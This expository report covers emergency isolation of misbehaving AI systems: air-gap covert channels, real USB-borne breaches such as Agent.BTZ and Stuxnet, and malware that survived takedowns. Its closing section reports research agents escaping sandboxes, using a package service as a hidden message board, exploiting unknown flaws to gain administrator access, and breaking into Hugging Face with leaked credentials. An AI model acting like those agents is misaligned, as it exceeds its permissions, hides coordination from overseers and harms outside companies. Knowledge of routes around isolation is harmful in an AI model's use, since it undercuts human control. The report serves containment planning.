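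The simplest defence is distance. NATO's standards grade equipment by how close an eavesdropper could get, so a device that radiates more must be kept further from the edge of the area its owner controls. Sites also keep systems that handle unencrypted secrets apart from those that handle only encrypted or public data, a practice called red-black separation. Some sites ban phones and smartwatches from certain zones. Guri notes that people try to get round such bans, that enforcing them takes staff, and that a blanket ban can slow down ordinary work. A ban also applies only within the site, and Sun and colleagues point out that standards for isolated networks generally don't cover other people's wireless equipment within about a hundred metres.

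Metal shielding weakens radio signals, but they may still carry data. Zhang and colleagues wrapped their already shielded video cable in four different materials, the best of which reduced the share of correct bits to 91%. By Shannon's formula, a channel with that error rate keeps more than half its original capacity if the errors fall at random. Shielding works better against weak signals at a distance. Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that metal shielding would solve the leakage they measured from a metre away, but not the leakage to a probe at the chip. ODINI shows that an enclosure built to stop radio waves may still let a magnetic field through.

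Operators can also remove the parts that carry the signal. Taking out speakers and microphones prevents ordinary ultrasonic links, though it leaves the computer unable to play sound. Zhang and colleagues recommend video connections that don't leak radio waves, such as optical fibre, and expect these to work better than shielding. But a computer needs its processor, memory and power supply, and experiments have used all three as transmitters.

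Jamming drowns a signal in noise. It can be effective, but Guri warns that ultrasonic jamming may disturb medical and industrial sensors and that its long-term effects are uncertain. Monitoring does not interfere with other equipment, but it produces many false alarms because ordinary screens, motion sensors and machinery constantly give off similar signals. Monitoring software on the isolated computer is also vulnerable to an attacker who has full control of that computer. Choi and colleagues suggest recording unusual changes in USB power, but they did not test a detector.

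In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, combines many of these measures. It governs the secure rooms, known as SCIFs, where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Its technical specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, sound insulation, and the pipes and ducts that pass through the walls. Portable electronic devices need approval. A government TEMPEST specialist reviews each room and decides what it needs, including whether it needs metal shielding, based on factors such as the equipment inside and how much of the surrounding space the occupants control.

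Nearly all of these protections take planning and construction. An operator who discovers that an AI system is misbehaving can unplug its network cables within minutes, but cannot line the building with metal or move it away from the road in that time. Isolating an ordinary data centre in an emergency therefore removes the fastest connections but leaves the physical emissions unchanged. Unless the site already had such protection, the operator can stop those emissions quickly only by cutting the power.

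## Real breaches of air-gapped networks

An attacker who wants to use radio or ultrasound must first get a program onto the isolated computer. In the real attacks that investigators have published, a USB drive almost always carried the program in, and it usually carried the stolen data out as well.

The broadest evidence is a review by the Slovak security company ESET (2021) of all publicly known malware built to attack air-gapped networks. ESET counted 17 "frameworks", or sets of malicious programs that work together, and all of them moved data across the gap on USB drives. ESET found no confirmed or suspected case of a framework using the kind of physical covert channel that researchers build in laboratories. The review mentions alleged sightings of such attacks elsewhere, but no published analysis has confirmed one.

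ESET counted malware only if it had a hidden way to communicate between the isolated system and the attacker without a network. That definition allows any medium, so a framework that used sound or radio would have qualified. It excludes people who copy files by hand.

For most of the frameworks, attackers first infected an online computer by ordinary means such as email. A program there waited for someone to plug in a drive that would later go into an isolated machine. In rarer cases no online computer was involved, and ESET concludes that the attackers had someone on site. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. They collected whatever their makers had specified in advance, and the makers could not change the instructions afterwards. The others could receive commands when the drive came back, although most supported only a few.

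### The US military networks in 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside a classified military network trying to send messages to the internet. The program was a worm, later named Agent.BTZ. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), it had turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June. It had since infected two American networks that have no connection to the internet, one for secret and one for top-secret material.

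Officials agree that a USB drive carried the worm in, but they give different accounts of how. Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive that was inserted into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that someone in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but eventually gave up looking for the one that started the infection.

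Some insiders doubted that a spy agency was involved. An article at Brookings quotes an officer who said that months of forensic work had never settled the matter, and its author wonders why an intelligence agency would launch such a feeble attack. Securelist's *Agent.btz*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, counts 63,021 affected users in 147 countries in 2011, with more in Russia than anywhere else. These figures don't settle the question either, because an ordinary criminal worm or a spying tool that had escaped its makers' control could have spread this way. If the sceptics are right, the worm entered some of the world's most closely guarded networks without anyone aiming it at them.

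The air gap seems to have been better at keeping data in than at keeping the worm out. The worm needed instructions from a command server before it could steal documents, and officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that it ever reached one or that secrets got out. Lynn's article describes only the possibility of a leak, calling the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data could be transferred abroad. However, the worm also wrote files of information about each infected computer onto any drive plugged into it, and people could carry those drives elsewhere. Whoever made Agent.BTZ may never have received these files, but Securelist found that Red October, a separate spying operation, later searched USB drives for them. Securelist's analyst estimated that tens of thousands of drives around the world still held them.

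An NSA team found a way to stop the worm in about a day. The worm kept sending requests for instructions, so the team devised a reply that made it shut down, and tested the reply successfully the afternoon after senior officials first heard of the breach. Removing the worm took far longer, because staff had to take infected computers offline one at a time and wipe their disks. The Pentagon banned USB drives from November 2008 until February 2010, which annoyed officers who used them to share combat imagery. New infections subsided early in 2009, but the whole clean-up lasted nearly 14 months, according to an account that Securelist quotes. Outside the military, Kaspersky's products still found the worm on 13,832 users' computers in 2013.

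### Stuxnet

Unlike Agent.BTZ, which was largely harmless without instructions, Stuxnet didn't need any. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a worm meant to destroy centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, could not count on a connection to the computers that controlled the enrichment plant at Natanz. Engineers at the security company Symantec, who analysed the worm in 2010, found that the makers had therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into it. When a copy reached a computer that controlled the right equipment, it began to interfere with the centrifuges' speed.

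Symantec traced the Stuxnet infections it could reconstruct to five organisations in Iran. Kaspersky later identified these as companies connected with industrial equipment, so a supplier or contractor probably carried the worm into the plant unknowingly. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. A small antivirus company in Belarus discovered the worm only in June 2010, at least a year after its release.

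Stuxnet spread well beyond its target. Symantec estimated in September 2010 that it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. Nearly all of these copies did no physical damage because they never reached the equipment they were built to attack. The makers had also programmed the worm to stop spreading in June 2012. The targeting and the end date both worked because the makers had built them in before release, so neither depended on anyone being able to recall the worm.

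Suppose that in the summer of 2009 somebody had discovered who made Stuxnet and disconnected all their computers. The copies already in Iran would have kept spreading, and any that reached Natanz could still have damaged centrifuges. Disconnecting the plant would not have helped either, since its control systems were already offline. The Iranians would still have needed to find the worm on their own machines and remove it.

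Sabotage of this kind requires the attacker to know the target in great detail beforehand. Stuxnet checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and its makers could not easily have adapted it if the plant had changed.

### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Recent attackers have tried to keep some control by sending instructions back and forth on the drives. In 2024 ESET described two toolsets that the spying group GoldenJackal had used against isolated government computers. The first appeared at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in August 2019, and ESET found the group's tools there again in July 2021. The group used the second against a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024.

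In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy breach, a portable drive picked up the malware from an online computer. Someone then took the drive to an isolated computer and probably opened a file stored on the drive. When the drive returned to the online computer, the malware sent the attackers a description of the isolated one. The attackers could then choose more programs to send on the next trip, and these ran without anyone opening them. Each exchange had to wait until an employee happened to carry the drive between the computers.

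Some of this is inference. ESET doesn't know how GoldenJackal got into the online computers, and it never found the component that first copied the malware to the drives or the one that must have copied stolen files off the isolated machine. It did find a program on the online side that took files from drives and sent them to the attackers. The dates are more certain. About five years passed between the first known attack at the embassy and ESET's public description of it.

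The best-documented recent example is Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026) describes one program that uses removable drives to carry commands in and data out, and another that infects the drives so that they spread the malware to new machines. The design is much like GoldenJackal's. Park analyses the tools in detail but doesn't identify any isolated network they entered, so the case is stronger evidence that attackers are preparing to breach such networks than that they have succeeded.

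USB drives also remain a popular way to infect ordinary computers. In August 2025 researchers found SnakeDisk, a worm that spreads through them. IBM X-Force's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* attributes it to a group aligned with China. SnakeDisk runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand, which seems to require that they be online.

### Why attackers use drives

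A USB drive is a better channel than almost anything in the laboratory studies. Carrying a full 64-gigabyte drive out of a building once a day moves an average of about six million bits per second, three times the speed at which the fastest radio experiment sent a real file across ten metres. The drive also works at any distance and can carry instructions back. A portable disk can hold a terabyte of model weights.

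An attacker who uses a removable drive doesn't need a receiver near the building. Someone who can get close enough to plant a receiver may be able to carry a drive instead. Attackers therefore have reason to use physical signals mainly where a site has stopped people from moving drives in and out but an attacker can still get within range.

In all these cases the gap failed where people had to move something across it. Officers needed their combat imagery on the classified network, and industrial plants need contractors to maintain their equipment. Some people carry data out on purpose. Despite the defences the Pentagon added after 2008, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied a vast amount of classified material without special malware and gave it to WikiLeaks.

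An operator who isolates an AI system in an emergency will also need to move files on and off it. Investigators will want to bring in their own tools and take out logs, and they will probably use portable drives unless somebody has planned for this. Lampson's rule is that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs. A rough equivalent here is that anything taken off the isolated system should go only to another isolated machine.

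### Could other attacks have gone unnoticed?

The lack of confirmed cases might only mean that defenders cannot see attacks that use physical signals. ESET partly concedes this. Security companies learn about new malware largely from reports their products send over the internet, and products on isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them.

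This blind spot probably makes drives look more dominant than they are. An infected drive eventually gets plugged into an ordinary computer, where antivirus software may find a copy of the malware, whereas a radio signal leaves no file on anyone else's machine. However, investigators who recovered the malware from the isolated computer could find the code that produced the signal. ESET compared the known frameworks and found no such code.

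Leaked documents can help avoid the problem because they sometimes reveal attacks that no defender caught. Three of ESET's 17 frameworks come from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. According to the documents, these tools operated between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a copy of any of them in use. They too relied on USB drives. Three tools from one agency are a small sample, but their inclusion did not depend on antivirus companies detecting them.

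The New York Times, however, reported in 2014, partly from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had used radio since at least 2008 to reach offline computers. The agency used small transmitters hidden in USB plugs or on circuit boards, which somebody had to install. Unlike the laboratory methods, this requires extra hardware, which ESET's count of malware doesn't cover. Still, it suggests that a well-equipped attacker will use radio when it is practical.

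Other discoveries show how long an operation can stay hidden. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculations. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) adds that fast16's targets included simulations of nuclear explosions. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* notes that the name had been public for years because it appears in NSA material leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. In June 2026 Antipov (2026) reported in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* that Chinese hackers had spied inside an isolated network unnoticed for ten years. Neither case is known to have involved a physical covert channel, but they make it hard to argue that someone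 would surely have noticed one by now.

Several kinds of evidence could clarify how common it is for attackers to signal across an air gap. Investigators might find signalling code in malware from a real victim, or a receiver hidden near a sensitive site. Governments that survey their own buildings for stray emissions may already know more than they have published. Further leaks of an agency's tools could be evidence either way, and a large collection with no signalling method in it would be evidence against such attacks being common.

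On present evidence, drives carried by people are very probably the main route across air gaps. It is much less certain that nobody has ever used the laboratory methods. ESET advises defenders to block what known malware does before spending money on defences against techniques that no one has been caught using. That seems right for most organisations, but a site holding something a foreign government would send a spy to steal has more reason to pay for both.

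## Malware that kept working after its origin was disabled

Stuxnet needed no contact with its makers, but nobody tested this by disabling their computers while it was spreading. Police and security companies regularly run that test on criminal malware. Much of this malware joins infected machines into a botnet, a group of computers controlled through a command server. In a takedown, investigators seize the command server or the web addresses that lead to it. They often replace it with their own server, called a sinkhole, which receives the infected machines' requests for commands and logs where they come from.

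Researchers can use sinkhole logs to count infected machines years after the attackers lost control of them. The logs, together with reports of later attacks, show that some malware kept spreading by itself, some lay idle until a different attacker took it over, and some came back because its operators rebuilt what they had lost. Some survived attempts to restart or repair the machine it was on, and some never had a single origin to disable.

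### Worms that kept spreading

The best-measured case is Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. About a third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Each day, infected computers looked for instructions at a new list of web addresses. The attackers needed to register only one, so defenders had to block the whole list every day. A coalition of companies and researchers began doing this in early 2009. Twice that March it failed to block the full list, and the attackers were able to update some of the machines, but they later abandoned the botnet.

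Conficker spread for almost two more years because it could copy itself without instructions. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of infected systems at well over six million in April 2010. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed nearly six years of sinkhole logs from 62 countries. In most of these countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently when the worm ran out of vulnerable computers. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takedown.

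After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage each week, which mathematicians call exponential decay:

N(t) = N(peak) × e^(−γt).

Here t is the number of weeks since the peak and γ is the rate of decay. In the median country γ was 0.009, a fall of 37% a year. At that rate the number of infections halves in about a year and a half and takes nearly ten years to fall to 1% of the peak. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

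Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn customers with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. With so few countries, the comparison could have missed a small benefit but should have detected a large one. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because the attackers no longer controlled it. Two North American providers said some customers disregarded repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were probably less likely than average to upgrade.

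The PlugX worm is another, smaller example of persistence, the ability of unauthorised access or code to survive restarts, repairs or the loss of its controller. PlugX is a spying tool that groups linked to the Chinese state have used for over 15 years. A version that appeared in 2020 copies itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer and can also collect files from machines with no network connection. It spread around the world, and its operators eventually abandoned one of its four known command servers.

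In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that server's internet address for seven dollars. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it within six months. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted it each day, and this daily figure is a better guide to the size of the botnet, because many home computers change address often and the six-month total includes the same machine repeatedly.

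### Deleting malware from other people's computers

PlugX has a self-delete command that whoever controls the server can send. The command cleans the computer but leaves the worm on any USB drive, which can infect the computer again. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a program that cleans drives, but it works only on drives plugged in at the time, and it moves and deletes files on them. They concluded that the worm's use of drives makes it "nearly unstoppable".

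Running commands on strangers' computers without permission is generally illegal, even to remove malware. Sekoia therefore offered national authorities a website where they could choose which networks in their own country to clean. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI first tested the command to make sure it did not disturb legitimate functions or collect the contents of people's files. It obtained the first of nine court warrants in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Most owners had not known about the infection, and the FBI asked their internet providers to inform them.

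Elsewhere, 34 countries asked for the sinkhole logs, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten did so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 59,475 deletion messages were sent to 5,539 addresses. Most of the authorities used the simpler command, which does not clean infected drives. Even if none of these addresses were American, the two operations together reached only about a tenth as many addresses as contacted the sinkhole on an ordinary day. The number of addresses is an imperfect measure of the number of computers, but the operations probably left most of the botnet in place.

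### Old infections under new control

Sekoia used the address it had bought for seven dollars to count the infected machines and help clean them. SecurityWeek reported that anyone else who took over the server could have sent commands to those machines.

Criminals used the Andromeda malware to install other malware. In November 2017, police from several countries shut down its infrastructure and arrested a man in Belarus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Police Dismantle Andromeda Botnet* reports that Microsoft redirected some 1,500 of Andromeda's web addresses to a sinkhole, and that about two million IP addresses contacted it within 48 hours.

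ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet* reports an estimate that up to 55% of the machines originally infected by Avalanche, a criminal network related to Andromeda, were still infected a year after police shut that network down. That is close to the 63% that Conficker's median rate would leave infected after a year. In 2021 Andromeda turned up on refurbished laptops that a UK government scheme had given to vulnerable children, according to Computer Weekly.

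Some of Andromeda's older web addresses had expired, and anyone could register them again. In December 2021 somebody plugged a USB drive carrying a 2013 version of Andromeda into a computer in Ukraine. *Mandiant uncovers new Russian attacks against Ukraine by Turla* (Williams, 2023) reports that a group had re-registered expired addresses, so computers with old infections now connected to it. The security company Mandiant discovered the operation in September 2022 and suspects that the group was Turla, a Russian state group that some experts also blame for the Agent.BTZ infections of 2008. The attackers studied the infected computers and installed new spying tools on those that interested them.

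Reports differ on who distributed the drives. Computer Weekly reports that Turla spread them in Ukraine. But in CyberScoop's *Notorious Russian hacking group appears to resurface with fresh cyberattacks on Ukraine*, John Hultquist of Mandiant says that the group exploited someone else's USB malware instead of releasing its own. If he is right, Turla did not have to break into these computers itself.

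Defenders can prevent such a takeover by keeping every old address registered until no infected machines remain, which could take a decade or more if infections decline as slowly as Conficker's. SecurityWeek quotes Mandiant's warning that the re-registered addresses remain a risk while infected USB drives are still in circulation. An isolated AI agent could leave the same opportunity for a takeover if it had installed a program that waited for instructions. The program might do nothing after the agent's isolation until a person or another agent worked out how to control it.

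### Botnets that came back

Emotet seemed a more complete success for the police. It began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details and grew into a service whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. US prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to police infrastructure. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called this redirection a new approach.

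The German federal police then used this control to send the machines an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. The update removed only Emotet and left any malware that other criminals had installed through it. By November Emotet was back, because the people who could rebuild it still had the code and willing business partners. A separate botnet called TrickBot installed a new version on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators did not need the old infections.

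More recent takedowns have disrupted malware for even shorter periods. In May 2025, Microsoft and police forces took down or blocked 2,300 web addresses belonging to Lumma, malware that steals passwords and other data. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* reports that it had returned by July. Also in May, an international operation took down the servers of DanaBot, another password stealer. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes a new version that appeared in November with rebuilt servers.

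State groups also rebuild their networks after a takedown. In early 2024 the US government announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of outdated home and small-office routers that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had used to hide its communications. The group soon began rebuilding the network, according to SecurityWeek.

Isolating an AI system can achieve more than an ordinary takedown. If the AI was acting alone, isolation disables the operator as well as the command server, so nobody is left to rebuild. Isolation would not prevent rebuilding if a copy of the weights was running elsewhere, or if people had their own reasons to restore what the AI had built.

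### Implants that survive restarts and repairs

A restart clears a computer's working memory, and reinstalling the software normally removes whatever an intruder added to the disk. Some malware survives both because it is stored in the code that a device runs before its main software starts.

On 25 September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding emergency directive to civilian federal agencies about such an implant in Cisco firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. CISA warned that the attackers could keep their access through restarts and software upgrades. Agencies had about a day to check their devices for signs of a break-in, and five days to permanently disconnect the models that Cisco was about to stop supporting. Cisco had seen implants persist this way only on older models, which lacked hardware to check the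 startup code.

In April 2026 CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described another implant, called Firestarter, on a federal agency's Cisco firewall. Intruders had installed it before the agency applied the September 2025 security updates, and they used it to get back in the following March. The updates had closed the flaw the intruders first used to enter but had not removed the implant. Cisco advised completely reinstalling the device's software. It added that the usual restart commands would not clear the implant, but unplugging the device would.

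In June 2023 Barracuda, a US security company, told customers to replace any of its email filters that had been hacked rather than try to repair them, regardless of which updates they had installed.

These cases matter for emergency isolation because operators often isolate an AI system by blocking its traffic at a firewall. If an intruder, human or AI, has already tampered with the firewall, its settings may show the traffic as blocked while some still passes. Unplugging the network cable avoids this risk for the connection that runs through it.

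### No single origin to disable

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When it reached a developer's computer, it stole credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Each developer who installed one could then become a new source of infection. CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. The security company Wiz found that a second version, which appeared in November, had created more than 25,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, many of them containing stolen credentials.

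By then, disabling the computer that the first copy came from would have changed nothing. However, all the infected packages passed through one repository, npm, which could delete them and block new ones. The stolen credentials took more work, because each affected developer or company had to find and replace every key the worm might have read. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, apparently missed one. In December 2025, attackers published a malicious version of its browser extension and stole about $8.5 million from its users. The company blamed a credential that had leaked during the November outbreak.

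Other attackers still use a command server but store its location on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers, because no authority or single company can delete an entry from it. An ordinary web address depends on a registrar, a company that a court can order to hand the address over.

The botnet Kimwolf, which consists mainly of hijacked Android TV boxes, began using the Ethereum blockchain to look up its command server's location after defenders disrupted it twice in December 2025. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers the change a direct response to the takedowns. Its analysis, *Kimwolf v7*, dates the discovery of the new version to 3 February 2026.

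On 19 March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, and US investigators seized web addresses and servers. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operation disrupted the botnets' communications but did not remove the malware from the devices. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a rebuilt version of Kimwolf was still in use in August, although police had arrested a man in May for allegedly running the botnet. It is unclear whether the same people made both versions.

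The blockchain protects the record of the server's location, but the server itself is an ordinary computer. Unit 42 traced a group of Kimwolf's servers to a single network in Saint Petersburg. Russian authorities could presumably disconnect them, but the operators could then enter a new location in the blockchain and the infected devices would find it. Unit 42 also analysed Aeternum, another botnet controlled through a blockchain, and likewise concluded that the design makes takedowns harder. Seizing addresses will not disable such a botnet for long, so defenders need to clean the devices, block their lookups or catch the operators.

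### Where cutting the source worked

WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, shows how quickly a worm can stop if its makers built in a single point of failure. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it that afternoon, without knowing this would stop the worm.

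One domain registration could stop every copy of the worm because each copy made the same check. It did not recover files that were already encrypted, and it did not help computers without internet access, which never received the response that would have stopped the worm. An organisation that cut its outside connection while WannaCry was spreading internally could make things worse, and security agencies advised against blocking the domain. Infections also persisted. In December 2018, Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the domain, counted contacts from more than 630,000 IP addresses in a single week. Earlier that year, a variant of the worm had halted production at the chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without scanning it.

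Cutting the source can also work when attackers depend on a service that the defender owns. Google describes a spying group that had broken into organisations in 42 countries. The group's malware could do little without orders, which came through commercial cloud services that Google controlled. Google shut down the group's cloud accounts and says this "effectively" cut its access to those victims. However, Google was judging its own operation, and the group could still try to break in again by another route.

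The takedown of Conficker partly succeeded. The worm's makers had built one of the largest botnets ever seen and made their money by selling fake antivirus software through it. After they lost control, the machines that were still infected kept spreading the worm but received no further orders from them. The takedown prevented most of what the makers might have done with the botnet, but for years it did little to reduce the number of infected machines.

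### What makes malware likely to survive

These cases are evidence of what allows malware to survive a takedown, but they cannot show how often it does. Researchers have little reason to write about malware that stops for good when its server goes offline, so the published record probably makes survival look more common than it is.

| Case | What defenders or owners did | Later activity | What kept it going |
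|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Blocked its command addresses from 2009 | Nearly a million infected machines after six years | Copied itself without orders |
| Andromeda | Shut down its infrastructure in 2017 | New spying through old infections after four years | Expired addresses and infected USB drives |
| Emotet | Seized its servers and uninstalled it in 2021 | New infections after ten months | Operators kept the code and had partners |
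| DanaBot | Seized its servers in 2025 | New version after six months | Operators rebuilt the servers |
| Kimwolf | Disrupted it twice in December 2025 | New version within two months | Server location stored on a blockchain |
| Firestarter | Updated the firewall in 2025 | Intruders returned after six months | Implant outlasted the updates |
| Shai-Hulud | Deleted infected packages in 2025 | Theft about a month after the second outbreak | A stolen credential still worked |

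Whether malware can copy itself without orders seems to matter most for how many machines stay infected. The harm those machines can still do depends more on whether the malware needs instructions to act. WannaCry carried everything it needed to encrypt files, so each new copy was dangerous at once. Machines infected with Conficker mostly waited for orders, so defenders could prevent further harm by keeping orders from reaching them, though they have to keep doing this for as long as infected machines remain.

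Neglect also helps malware survive. Asghari and colleagues found that the level of digital development and the share of pirated software together explained 78% of the differences between countries in Conficker's peak, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. With digital development held equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. Well-run companies probably clean up faster, but the federal agency with the Firestarter implant had followed official instructions and still missed it.

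The most effective clean-ups used the malware's own command system. The FBI deleted PlugX this way, and the German police did the same with Emotet. In both cases investigators had taken over the server or its address. If they had only switched the server off, the infected machines would have kept trying to contact it, and investigators would have had no way to count the machines or command them to delete the malware.

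## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its own AI agents. During testing, they had escaped their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI took one compromised service offline on 5 July, before the break-in. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping them at their source on 19 July. No other AI incident has such a full public record of what each containment step ended and what it left in place.

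Much of that record comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives a separate account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control.

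### One permitted connection

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents in them sometimes needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a package service that ran on OpenAI's own machines and could download packages from the internet. Many agents logged in with the same credential. Artifactory was close to what Lampson called a legitimate channel, because the agents needed it for their work.

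On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. They did not need to exploit a security flaw, because the shared credential allowed them to write files.

By 26 May, agents had also used the package service to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run with limited web access found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and used them to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, but agents were already leaving software on another company's computers in May.

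In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The people who would lead the response in July did not know what that team had seen.

The next warning came during tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. On 26 June agents used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

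### The shutdown of 5 July

The run continued for another week, until the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and add-ons that let agents run commands. They took the service offline on 5 July, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early the next morning. It blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and new runs no longer received the shared credential.

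These measures removed the agents' accounts, their add-ons and the access that depended on the old credentials. They also wiped the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect. The responders did not understand how important the board was, so they had little reason to ask whether agents would build another.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website. By the end of that day the agents had a new message board, which worked differently from the first.

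After the rebuild, the package service was still connected to both the agents and the internet, and the new version had other flaws that nobody yet knew about. The test hadn't changed either. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board were among those 198.

### What the model may have learned from the first board

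Rebuilding the package service did not change the weights of the model behind most of the agents. OpenAI never meant to release this research model, which was in training while the first message board existed. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its weights change to make whatever earned a high score more likely. If agents scored well after getting help from the board, training would have strengthened the tendency to look for such help, and deleting the board afterwards would not weaken that tendency.

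OpenAI looked for this effect by reviewing the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board during later tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident closely, also suspects training is key to what went wrong.

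This is good evidence that the tendency grew during training, but weaker evidence that the first board caused it. OpenAI thinks the behaviour started with ordinary teamwork training, in which agents get an official tool for talking to each other. The agent that founded the main July board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, also seems to have worked out the idea for itself. Wijk and colleagues describe how it found that it could create folders in the package service and saw that other agents were using the same service. About seven hours later, it decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. A model with no experience of message boards might have done this too.

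OpenAI could test this by training the same model without the board and repeating the July runs, but it has not reported doing so. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

IST's review had examples of every kind of lasting effect except a change to later models through training. The research model is probably an example of that, though nobody knows how large the effect was. The agents' own successes changed the weights, which is a more direct route than old text ending up in new training data.

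### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July agents took control of a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. They also used a credential that was already public to begin storing files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

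Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that used a previously unknown flaw to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials for the company's internal systems. That afternoon another agent used a second unknown flaw to run commands there. In under 13 hours the agents went from one server process to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of servers that work together). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

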